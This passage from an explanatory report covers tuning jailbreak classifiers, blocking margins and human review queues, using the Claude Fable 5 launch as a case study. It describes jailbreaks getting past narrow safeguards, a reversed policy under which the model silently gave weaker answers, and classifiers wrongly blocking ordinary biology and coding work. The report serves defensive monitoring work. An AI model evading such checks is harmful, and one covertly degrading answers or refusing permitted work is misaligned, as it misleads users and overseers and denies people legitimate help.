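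The rule also assumes that all wrong blocks do equal harm, but some do more than others. If half of the false positives were failed jailbreak attempts, as in an earlier illustration, blocking them would do almost no harm because the model would have refused anyway. Only about 5,000 wrong blocks a day would matter, and the break-even ratio would fall to about 59. Blocking every flag would then be worthwhile even if a miss did only 100 times as much harm as a wrong block. On the other hand, a user whose work triggers the classifier every day is harmed much more than someone who gets one refusal.

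For any other action, W is the loss from taking it wrongly and M is the harm it prevents when the flag is right. The values below are invented for a service where a miss is as bad as 1,000 wrong blocks, and the unit is again one wrong block.

| Action | Cost when wrong | Harm prevented when right | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the request to a weaker model | 0.2 | 800 | 0.025% |
| Block the reply | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
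| Have a person read the conversation | 3 | 200 | 1.5% |
| Close the account | 500 | 3,000 | 14% |

With these costs, a precision of 0.84% would justify a block or a switch to a weaker model, but not an account closure or a review of randomly chosen flags. Reviewing only the highest-scoring flags would be worthwhile.

The harm from a missed jailbreak relative to the harm from a wrongly blocked conversation is hard to estimate, especially when a miss might contribute to a rare catastrophe. The ratio also varies by subject, since help with a nerve agent does far more damage than an explicit story. But any blocking policy implies a ratio, and a developer who writes it down gives critics a specific number to dispute.

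### Fable 5 and the safety margin

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request that a classifier flagged, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that the new model could give attackers help with hacking and biology that they couldn't get elsewhere. The classifiers therefore covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also covered distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's output. Anthropic gave a small group of vetted organisations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

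Anthropic also began storing all traffic on the model for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for new jailbreaks and find false positives. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train new models on it. This storage slightly reduces every user's privacy, whether or not a classifier flags them. The consultancy Forrester described safety monitoring and potential government visibility as "now adjacent concepts" in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

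The requests that the company blocks as a safety margin are clearest in cybersecurity, where Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as building ransomware
- high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, which attackers and security professionals both do
- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- benign uses, such as debugging

The classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two categories. They are expected to allow many low-risk dual uses but still block a large fraction, which makes up most of the margin. The margin also includes some benign requests.

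The margin makes misses less likely, because a harmful request that looks slightly safer than it is will probably still be blocked. It also limits the damage from some jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks get only one narrow behaviour past the classifiers, and when the margin is wide, that behaviour is often one the company blocked only as a precaution.

For biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched with nearly all biology queries blocked, because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The cost rule can support this choice, because a biology student wrongly sent to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer and loses little compared with no release.

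But the choice also depends on how rare dangerous requests are. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in a million blocked requests would have given someone serious help towards a weapon. Blocking would then be worthwhile only if that help did about a million times as much harm as a weaker answer to a biology question. A catastrophe could plausibly do that much harm. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the real rate.

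### What the classifiers caught

Users soon found harmless requests that triggered the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade, although the model answered it normally soon afterwards. Claburn's *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (2026) reported similar customer complaints and noted that refusals had also annoyed security researchers after earlier releases. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* listed a bug report about a refusal to edit the résumé of an application security architect. Another user asked Anthropic to allow work on software for managing non-research laboratories.

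*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested the problem more systematically with 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
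| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, so at that point it was probably reacting more to the subject than to the danger. The test was small and was run at a single point in time, and its overall block rate of 36% depends on which subjects were chosen. None of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics were blocked, but the true combined rate for those subjects could still be as high as about 7%. The test does show that the safeguards heavily burdened students, teachers and medical staff, while people working on other subjects might never have noticed them.

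Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Its weapons-only classifiers, which covered far fewer subjects, triggered on 0.38% and 0.05% of traffic. The 5% includes requests that Anthropic intended to block, so it is not a false-positive rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so a penetration tester's blocked request counts as a correct block. On the example service, the same request would count as a false positive unless it were a successful jailbreak.

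If the example service sent 5% of its conversations to a weaker model and caught every successful jailbreak, it would make about 5,000 fallbacks for each jailbreak it caught. The policy would be worthwhile if a missed jailbreak did more than 5,000 times as much harm as a wrong fallback. That could be true of help with biological weapons, but it is much less likely for milder violations.

Some people who accepted the approach still thought the settings were too strict. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, welcomed the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the visible cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating, but within Anthropic's rights and intellectually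 consistent.

### Limits that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that drew much stronger criticism. When a classifier detected work on building frontier language models, Fable 5 deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, far less than its visible safeguards. The company said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers who might build equally powerful models without similar protections.

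The rate was low, but nobody outside the company could detect the mistakes. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* points out that users can see a wrong refusal and work around it, but can't notice a silently weakened answer. They won't complain about it either, so the developer loses one way of finding false positives. Anyone testing the model might also publish misleading results.

Goldman reports that the criticism came from both open-source researchers and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Howard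 objected to the policy itself, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't resolve his complaint.

Anthropic reversed the decision within two days of the launch, apologised, and said flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, while invisible ones could be narrower and ship sooner with very few false positives. The company had therefore accepted mistakes that were rarer but much harder to correct. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

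Visible fallbacks still caused problems for outside evaluators. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Through Anthropic's API, a flagged request was refused unless the evaluator had set up a fallback.

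### A minor jailbreak with a large cost

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code that demonstrated an exploit. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

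Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, though it acknowledged that it knew little of the details. This miss gave an attacker almost no help, and the severity scale Anthropic later drafted assigns its lowest grade to a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools. But it led to every user losing access to the model for 19 days. A developer estimating M has to include how governments and customers will react, which is a reason to choose a wider margin.

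Fable 5 returned with a classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Techzine complained that the classifier's margin now covered "pretty clearly benign use cases", so users were bound to be frustrated. Anthropic had already described the false positives as a tradeoff for making the model's other abilities widely available.

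### Later changes

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology content the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, and retrained it. In the company's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 can now answer everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, but it still passes virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. It didn't publish a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier now misses more of that content.

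Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of the drop comes from a policy change. Anthropic now lets the model look for vulnerabilities in source code, which it considers more useful to defenders than to attackers. The announcement also describes the improvement as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, but that measure includes correct blocks.

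Fable 5.1's system card reports that the classifiers got the top score on a test of harmful cybersecurity requests, and that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This gives some reassurance about how often the classifiers miss harmful requests, although Anthropic chose the test examples. Anthropic kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

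Users also got more ways to correct mistakes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that they can switch back to Fable, edit the request or report a wrong block. Switching back may not help while the original request remains in the conversation. The checks also cover files and search results, so a user can trigger a fallback with text they didn't write.

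To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-model classifiers block before any reply. It doesn't charge for requests blocked this way in other categories. A false positive in the charged categories therefore also costs the user money, but Anthropic says these categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

Anthropic offers verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences professionals whose ordinary work looks dangerous, and approved users get less restrictive safeguards. Vetting lowers the chance that a flagged request comes from an attacker, so the same flag may no longer justify a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a milder form of this for ordinary accounts, in which the company considers "account trust signals" to reduce false positives.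 But attackers may try to look trustworthy, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated ones disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research.

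## Set the threshold to fit the review budget

The example service's loose threshold produces 10,085 flags a day, but its staff can read only 500. If reviewers take flags in order of arrival, which jailbreaks they find depends on chance. Sorting the flags first gives much better results.

### Rank by score and severity

The procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate the chance, p, that each conversation is a successful jailbreak, from the share of past conversations with similar scores that turned out to be real.
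2. Multiply p by a weight for how much harm that kind of jailbreak could do.
3. Sort the day's conversations by the result.
4. Read from the top and stop when the day's reviews run out.

Suppose the developer gives help with biological weapons a weight of 100 and explicit stories a weight of 1. A conversation with a 2% chance of being a weapons jailbreak then gets a priority of 2, ahead of one with a 40% chance of being an explicit story, which gets 0.4. The weights should reflect what a reply would let someone do, which automatic labels capture poorly. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter test of actionable harm.

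Security teams face the same choice with alerts from computer networks. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual fixed threshold with a ranked list that analysts work down until their time runs out, because hand-set thresholds usually produce too many alerts or too few. One of their data sets had 44 real alerts among 9,186, a proportion close to that among the example service's flags. The top 10% of their ranking contained 43 of the 44, while ranking by severity level alone would have found 28.6 on average. In a second set, with 51 real alerts among 1,819, their ranking found 50 and the severity ranking 7.7. Both sets came from test networks with simulated users, whose alerts may be easier to sort than those from real networks.

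### Precision among the top k

The usual measure for a ranked list is precision at k. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (Khaleghpour and McKinney, 2026) defines it for fraud investigators as the share of illicit transactions among the k highest-scoring ones. For a jailbreak screen, k is the number of conversations the review budget covers.

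The example service has only 100 successful jailbreaks a day, so its precision at 500 can't exceed 20%. A result of 10.8% would mean reviewers had found 54 of the 100. That count would vary by chance between about 40 and 70 from day to day, so a weekly average is more informative.

A developer can also read precision at k from a precision–recall curve. If P is the number of successful jailbreaks a day, a threshold with a given recall and precision produces this many flags:

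flags = recall × P ÷ precision

Setting the flags equal to k and rearranging gives

precision = recall × (P ÷ k)

This is a straight line through the origin. For the example service, P ÷ k is 0.2, so the line reaches 20% precision at full recall. Thresholds below the line produce more flags than people can read, so the best threshold for the budget is where the line crosses the curve. The loose threshold has 85% recall and 0.84% precision, far below the 17% precision that the budget requires at that recall. The method works only if the developer has drawn the curve for the service's real base rate.

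*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) reports other measures that could help a team with limited time. These are recall among the top K% of transactions, the number of alerts per 10,000 transactions, and recall at the lowest threshold that gives 90% precision. The paper sets that threshold on data from an earlier period and tests it on a later one. Requiring 90% precision makes sense there because each alert takes an hour of an analyst's time, but the example service's classifier falls far short of that precision.

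### Loose and strict thresholds compared

Suppose the developer raises the example service's threshold until the classifier flags 0.004% of conversations that are not successful jailbreaks. Suppose also that recall drops to 60% on known techniques and 1% on novel ones. The classifier then flags 54 successful jailbreaks and 400 other conversations a day, or 454 in total.

| | Loose threshold, 500 flags read at random | Strict threshold, every flag read |
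|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 10,085 | 454 |
| Successful jailbreaks among them | 85 | 54 |
| Precision | 0.84% | 11.9% |
| Successful jailbreaks found | 4.2 a day | 54 a day |
| Novel jailbreaks found | 1 every 5 days | 1 every 10 days |

Reviewers find about 13 times as many successful jailbreaks with the strict threshold as with the loose one, and they read slightly less. They find only half as many novel jailbreaks, because the loose threshold flags 4 of the 10 that occur each day, and reviewers who read its flags at random get to about one in 20.

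The strict threshold would find more novel jailbreaks too if its recall on them were higher. The break-even recall is

40% × 500 ÷ 10,085 = 1.98%

If the strict threshold had a recall of 3%, it would find a novel jailbreak about every three days and be better in every respect. At 1%, the developer has to choose between finding many known jailbreaks and finding a few more novel ones.

The difference between 1% and 3% recall is hard to measure. In 100 days, reviewers would find about 10 novel jailbreaks with the strict threshold and 20 with the loose one, too few to settle the question quickly. Testing both thresholds on jailbreak families left out of the training data would be faster. Such low recall is plausible for some families, since one detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught 0.2% of a family at a much looser setting.

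The figures for the strict threshold are favourable assumptions. An earlier illustration assumed that recall fell more sharply, leaving 40 successful jailbreaks among 1,040 flags, and both assumptions can't hold for the same classifier. If recall did fall that sharply, reviewers who read a random 500 of the 1,040 flags each day would find about 19 successful jailbreaks, still more than four times as many as with the loose threshold.

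As with the blocking policies, the flags that a looser threshold adds are the least likely to be successful jailbreaks. Only about 1 in 310 of the 9,631 flags between the two thresholds is one. *CT0* (2026) describes a real example, a cybersecurity model with a fast first-stage detector that was run on 2,000 harmful requests in jailbreak-style wording and 210 harmless requests in similar wording.

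| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 raised recall by 6.6 points and the false-positive rate by 9.5 points. Requests that scored between the two thresholds were therefore slightly more typical of the harmless group than of the harmful one, and flagging them would be worse than flagging at random. Only about 20 harmless prompts scored in that range, so the comparison is rough. A developer can compare any two thresholds this way by dividing the gain in recall by the gain in the false-positive rate. If the result is far below the classifier's overall likelihood ratio, reviewers should read the extra flags last.

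### A fixed threshold or a fixed daily count

Ranking a whole day's conversations means waiting until the day ends. A developer who wants reviewers to start sooner can use the score of the 500th-ranked conversation on recent days as today's threshold. If that threshold stays fixed, the number of flagged conversations will drift away from the budget as traffic, users and the model change. The developer can instead keep the daily count at 500 and let the threshold move. Both approaches can fail, but the failures look different in the data.

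| Change in the example service | Strict threshold stays fixed | Daily count stays at 500 |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic grows by 20% | 545 flags a day, so 45 more wait each day | The lowest score read rises, and recall falls slightly |
| False positives double after a model update | 854 flags a day, so 354 more wait each day | The lowest score read rises, and precision falls |
| Successful jailbreaks rise tenfold | 941 flags a day, more than half of them real | Precision rises, but at least half of the jailbreaks go unread |
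| Users switch to a technique that scores low | Flags and precision both fall | The lowest score read and precision both fall |

With a fixed threshold, most failures are easy to see because the queue grows. After a month of doubled false positives, more than 10,000 flags would be waiting, about three weeks' reading. With a fixed count, reviewers would still read 500 conversations a day and finish on time, so the queue would not show the problem. But if they could not tell which of the day's 854 flags were most likely to be real, they would find about 32 successful jailbreaks a day instead of 54.

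The last row of the table is the worst case, because both approaches make it look as if jailbreaks have become rarer. The developer can help detect this by planting jailbreaks and checking what share of them would have ranked in the day's top 500, though planted jailbreaks cover only known techniques. A daily log should also include the lowest score read, the number of conversations above a reference threshold, the age of the oldest unread flag and the number of confirmed jailbreaks.

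Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a rule between the two. Social media platforms commonly remove posts that score above one fixed threshold, keep those below another and send the rest to reviewers. They argue that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time when few posts arrive and cause long delays when many do. In their example, Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers.

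Their rule sends a post to reviewers only if the expected harm from leaving the decision to the software exceeds the harm from making other posts wait. It estimates the harm from waiting using the number of similar posts already in the queue, so the threshold rises as the queue grows. In their simulations, the rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. Their theory assumes that reviewers always judge correctly. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that they also measured performance against a benchmark in which reviewers immediately read every post sent to them. The later paper instead compares its method with the best policy that faces the same queue.

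On a social platform, reviewers are often most useful on posts in the middle of the score range, where the software is least sure. In the example service for jailbreaks, however, even the strict threshold's flags have only a 12% chance of being real, so the highest-scoring flags are usually also the most uncertain. Ranking by score therefore gives reviewers both the likeliest jailbreaks and the cases where the software is least sure.

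A simulation of payment fraud gives some evidence against fixed quotas. *PixSim* (2026) compared two ways of choosing alerts for analysts with limited time. One used a minimum probability of fraud, and the other took a fixed share of the highest scores in the last hour or two, reducing the share as the queue grew. The fixed share did worse on average in every scenario with a good scorer. With half the usual number of analysts, its measure of fraud losses was 0.399, compared with 0.314 for the probability cut-off, partly because more alerts expired unread. An hourly share is a cruder quota than a daily ranking, but the result suggests that the developer can cap the day's reading at 500 and also set a minimum probability, below which reviewers stop even if they have time left. The cost rule for actions gives that minimum.

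Accounts of how companies set such limits are usually brief. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) reports that Worldline, a payments company, lets investigators check 100 cards a day, a number chosen for "cost and work organization considerations". The AI developer Anthropic can use Claude's urgency ratings to rank conversations, but a developer with such ratings still needs a cut-off that fits the number of reviewers.

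### Separate thresholds by harm category

A single threshold for every kind of harm ignores the severity weights. If M is the weight for a category and v is the lowest priority that reviewers have time for, a conversation in that category is worth reading when

p > v ÷ M

The developer adjusts v until the categories together produce 500 conversations a day. These cut-offs use invented weights and a v of 0.5.

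| Category | Weight | Lowest chance worth reading |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 100 | 0.5% |
| Malware | 10 | 5% |
| Explicit stories | 1 | 50% |

Reviewers would read an average flag from the loose threshold, which has a 0.84% chance of being real, if it concerned weapons but not if it concerned malware. If the last weapons conversation they read has a higher priority than the last malware one, the developer should move some reviews from malware to weapons.

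Large weights also magnify errors in estimating p. If the developer overestimates p tenfold for biology conversations, perhaps because the classifier reacts to ordinary coursework, harmless biology questions could take up the whole review budget. A maximum number of reviews for each category would limit this problem, and a minimum would keep the developer informed about categories where known jailbreaks are rare.

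Small categories are slow to measure. If reviewers read 50 weapons conversations a day and confirm nothing, then by the rule of three they need 600 conversations, or 12 days, to show that fewer than 0.5% are real jailbreaks. The developer should therefore change the category thresholds slowly, except after a known jailbreak or a model update.

### Reserve some reviews for lower scores

If reviewers read only the highest-scoring conversations, they never learn whether the classifier is wrong about the rest. Lykouris and Weng call this problem selective sampling. Only the posts that the classifier sends to reviewers get labels, and the developer trains the next version on those labels. Lykouris and Weng propose a second queue for posts whose labels would improve future decisions. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it holds only one at a time so that it doesn't use up their capacity.

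In the example service, the strict threshold leaves 46 reviews a day unused, so a reserve of that size takes no reviews away from the strict threshold's flags. Using it to read a random sample of the other 9,631 loose-threshold flags would find a novel jailbreak about every 54 days. Reserving another 100 reviews a day would find an additional one about every 25 days, but reviewers would then skip 100 of the strict threshold's flags and could miss up to 12 known-technique jailbreaks each day. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the developer learns from another use of a known technique. That may be little, though each one still identifies an account to act on.

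Carcillo and colleagues tested reserving some checks for exploration, using 12 million card transactions over 60 days. Their baseline checked the 100 highest-scoring transactions every day, and they compared it with using 5 of those checks to explore. Picking the 5 at random, or by how unusual they looked, made the system significantly worse, and picking cases the classifier was unsure about did not beat the baseline. Exploring meant giving up checks on high-scoring cards, which were far more likely to be fraudulent. About 62% of cards scoring above 0.99 were fraudulent, compared with 0.35% of those scoring between 0.49 and 0.51.

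Their main measure was precision among the top 100, which would rise little if exploring uncovered a new kind of fraud that was still rare. The result is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of exploring than about its benefits. The best method was to read only the top 100 and add 1,000 randomly chosen transactions to the training data, labelled as genuine without a check, which raised precision by 5.84%. A developer could do the same with conversations, since 1,000 chosen at random each day from the example service would include a successful jailbreak only about once in 100 days.

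*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about reviewing the highest-scoring cases, but suggests that investigators also search actively for rare cases. Active searching takes more effort per case found. It is most useful when fraud is very rare and takes several distinct forms, and both are true of jailbreaks.

### What a queue of false alarms does to reviewers

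All these calculations assume that reviewers judge every conversation correctly. Most evidence on how well people do under these conditions comes from security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the effect of false alarms. Its participants, recruited through computing courses, mailing lists and an IT security office at a US university, judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from distant cities. Half the alarms were false for 25 people and 86% were false for another 26, about the same share as with the example service's strict threshold.

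| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall in precision from 80% to 33% follows from the precision formula, not from worse judgment. Someone who escalated 83% of real alarms and 21% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second. Both groups judged about the same share of alarms correctly. The clearer difference was in time, as the second group took 40% longer. The experiment lasted under an hour and did not test professional analysts as a group, so it can't show the effects of months of false alarms. In an earlier phishing study cited in the paper, people did become worse at spotting real attacks when 99% of emails were harmless. About the same share of flags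 are false at the example service's loose threshold.

Professional reviewers also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of one security centre judged real alarms from their own systems. They decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. If the example service's reviewers were right 83% of the time on both kinds of flag, they would confirm 45 of the strict threshold's 54 successful jailbreaks and wrongly confirm 68 of its 400 other flags. Fewer than half of the confirmed cases would be real jailbreaks. If they reviewed 500 random flags from the loose threshold instead, only about 4% of the confirmed cases would be real. A second person should therefore check every confirmed case, which would add about 113 readings a day with the strict threshold.

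The largest measurement comes from a US supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. They sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the last 20 months by cause.

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 27% |
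| Benign triggers | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly detects what its rule describes but has an innocent explanation. The centre's own contractors, for example, triggered 2.7 million alerts while testing its defences. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) had already surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*, and found that most of what analysts call false positives are benign triggers. Jailbreak screens will have them too, for instance from a developer's own red-teamers. Exempting known sources shortens the queue without changing the threshold, but anyone who uses an exempt account can then escape review.

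Counting alerts also exaggerates the number of attacks analysts had to find. Of the 1,114 alerts that Yang and colleagues linked to successful attacks, 1,101 came from a single break-in. A jailbreak screen can group flags by account before ranking them, so one persistent user doesn't fill the day's list. Yang and colleagues also found that network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks during the four years.

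The time each alert takes to review determines how many reviewers the developer needs. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour. At that rate, reviewing 500 conversations takes 42 hours, or a little over five eight-hour shifts, and reviewing all 10,085 flags from the loose threshold would take 105 shifts. *After the Breach* (2024) found that 5 of 11 systems for analysing security alerts ranked the alerts, but only one took analysts' time into account.

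*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) gives two measures that can show a queue is too long. They are the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision and the drop in an analyst's accuracy between the start of a shift and a later point. A jailbreak team can measure the drop in accuracy by planting cases with known answers early and late in a shift. If accuracy falls, fewer but more careful reviews may find more jailbreaks.

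### Wait for several signals

A developer can also save reviews by waiting for more evidence about an account before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* models a defender facing this choice and calculates how long to wait after a signal before acting. The optimal rule is hard to put into practice, so the paper also derives a simpler, short-sighted one. In simulations, this rule beat two common policies, one based on the probability of an intrusion and the other, known as m-strike, on a fixed number of signals.

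To illustrate the m-strike policy, suppose the example service has 5 million accounts with two conversations a day each, and the loose threshold wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations, with each false flag independent of the others. Suppose also that some accounts use a successful jailbreak four times in a month, roughly the average among users of well-known jailbreak prompts in WildChat. The table shows which accounts would reach each number of flags in 30 days.

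| Flags needed | Harmless accounts | Accounts with four known-technique jailbreaks | Accounts with four novel jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 291,000 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 2 | 8,500 | 99.6% | 52% |
| 3 | 165 | 95% | 18% |

Waiting for three flags filters out almost all the harmless accounts and still catches most people who rely on known techniques. But it misses most people who use new ones, and anyone who succeeds only once. It also gives a persistent user time to do harm.

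False flags are not independent in practice. If ordinary work triggered the classifier in 10% of conversations on each of 5,000 accounts, about 4,700 of those accounts would reach three flags in a month, far more than the 165 in the table. An account's third flag for the same kind of harmless work adds almost no evidence. A developer should therefore give more weight to flags of different kinds than to repeated flags of the same kind.

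Uetz and colleagues found support for this in their network alerts. They compared five ways of scoring an alert, using average AUROC across eight data sets. Counting the different types of alert on one machine within an hour scored 0.87, counting all alerts within a minute scored 0.81, and a weighted combination of all five methods scored 0.92. These methods used alerts from both before and after the one being scored, which meant a delay of up to half an hour. With only earlier alerts, the combination's score fell to 0.75. Attackers who know the method could spread their activity out over time, though the researchers expect this to be difficult because a single step often triggers several rules.

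The way a developer combines an account's scores also affects which accounts get reviewed. Carcillo and colleagues ranked bank cards by combining the scores of their transactions, and compared three formulas. Taking the highest score ignores repeated suspicious activity. One weighted average took repetition into account, but a single harmless purchase could push a suspicious card down the list. A third formula counted only high scores and avoided both problems. An account on a chat service may hold hundreds of harmless conversations, and these should not push a suspicious account down the list.

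## Add a second check and combine evidence

Staff at the example service can read 500 conversations a day. The loose threshold flags 10,085, and the strict one misses nearly all novel jailbreaks. A cascade can do better than either. A lightweight classifier with a loose threshold scores all traffic, a more accurate classifier scores only what the first flagged, and reviewers read only what both flagged.

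### What the second classifier changes

The second classifier checks only the conversations that the first one flagged, where successful jailbreaks are about 840 times as common as in all traffic. It may therefore be useful even if its error rate would be too high for screening all traffic.

Suppose the second classifier keeps 77 of the 81 known-technique jailbreaks it receives, 2 of the 4 novel ones, and 2% of the 10,000 false positives. These figures are assumptions, like the rest of the example.

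| | Loose threshold alone | Strict threshold alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 10,085 | 454 | 279 |
| Successful jailbreaks among them | 85 | 54 | 79 |
| Novel jailbreaks among them | 4 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Precision | 0.84% | 11.9% | 28% |

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The second classifier keeps 93% of the successful jailbreaks and 2% of the false positives, so its likelihood ratio is about 46. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 118 by that ratio gives odds of 79 to 200.

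The cascade finds 25 more jailbreaks a day than the strict threshold and leaves 221 reviews unused. But the second classifier drops six jailbreaks that the first one caught, and it can't recover the 15 that the first one missed because it never receives them.

This example assumes a good second classifier. The judge in FAR.AI's tests wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, close to the 2% assumed here, but it missed 23.6% of real successes, compared with the 7% assumed here. With the judge's error rates, the cascade would leave 295 flags a day, 65 of them real.

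### Choosing the first threshold

In a cascade, a flag from the first classifier only sends the conversation on to the second, so the first threshold can be much looser than one that blocks replies or fills a review queue. Computing cost sets one limit. If the second classifier runs on a fraction f of the traffic, then

total cost = cost of the first classifier + f × cost of running the second on everything

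In the example service, the first classifier sends about 0.1% of traffic to the second. Even if the second classifier cost 100 times as much per conversation as the first, it would add only 10% to the cost of screening.

The review budget also limits how many false positives the second classifier can let through. If 79 of the day's 500 reviews go to successful jailbreaks, at most 421 can go to false positives. A looser first threshold produces more false positives, so the second classifier must remove a larger share of them to stay within that limit.

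| First classifier's false-positive rate | False positives passed on | Largest share the second may keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 4.2% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.42% |
| 5.5% | 550,000 | 0.077% |

The lower rows are less demanding than they look, because the conversations that a looser threshold adds have lower scores, and a better classifier should be able to dismiss most of them. The table also leaves out that a looser threshold would send the second check some of the 15 jailbreaks that the first classifier now misses.

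### When both classifiers make the same mistakes

If the second classifier instead keeps 20% of the false positives, 2,079 flags a day remain and precision is only 3.8%. Reviewers who read 500 of these flags at random would find 19 successful jailbreaks, compared with 54 using the strict threshold alone. For reviewers to find more than 54 this way, the second classifier has to keep less than about 6.5% of the false positives.

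It is plausible that a second classifier would flag about 20% of the first one's false positives, because conversations that one classifier wrongly flags tend to be wrongly flagged by the next. The first classifier has already screened out recipes and history homework, so its false positives are conversations about poisons, malware, and characters who commit crimes. A second classifier trained on similar examples will probably flag the same conversations. A developer who tested it on ordinary traffic might measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% and expect it to keep 10 of the 10,000 false positives, but at 20% it would keep 2,000.

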